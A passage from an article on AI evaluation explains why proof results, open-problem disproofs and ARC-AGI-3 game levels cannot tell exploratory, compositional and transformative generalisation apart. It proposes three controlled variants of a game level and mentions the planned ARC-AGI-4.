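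Success with proofs may also not carry over to research whose results are harder to check. A flawed proof fails at a specific step, and a proof checker such as Lean can reject it automatically, so a model can try thousands of alternatives. In open-ended research, a model may get no sign that its first idea was mediocre, and more attempts would help only if someone could recognise the best one.

### Why these tests do not separate the three kinds

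To tell exploratory, compositional and transformative generalisation apart, testers need to know which method a model has learned and then change one aspect of the problem. None of these tests meets both conditions.

ARC-AGI-3's games have several mechanics, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones, much as a compositional test does. Its designers avoided games that only scale up a single mechanic, which would have tested exploratory generalisation. But a later level can introduce a new mechanic, require a longer plan and make the player's usual strategy fail, all at once. The score doesn't separate these demands, so if a model finishes four levels and fails the fifth, any of them could have caused the failure.

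Testers can't vary an open problem. They can compare a finished proof with the literature, as with the unit-distance disproof, but their view of how the model used known methods depends on how broadly they describe those methods. The model extended a single method if "using number theory to place points" counts as one, but combined two if grids and towers of number systems count separately.

The games could support a cleaner test because their early levels introduce the same mechanics to every player. Testers therefore know what a model has been shown in the game, even if they don't know what it learned in training. In a game like vc33, testers could make three versions of the next level. The first could have more objects to adjust, the second could combine changing volumes with another mechanic the player had practised separately, and the third could look familiar but make the practised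 strategy impossible. Data from human players would help make the versions equally difficult. A model that did as well as people on the first two but much worse on the third would probably have trouble changing method within a game. A good result on the third would be harder to interpret than a bad one, because the model's training might have included games with the same twist.

According to Faisal, the foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will consist of tasks that require new ideas. That aim is closest to transformative generalisation. To prove that a solution needed a new idea, the designers will have to show that the methods that models have already learned fail on the task, which is harder than keeping the answer hidden.
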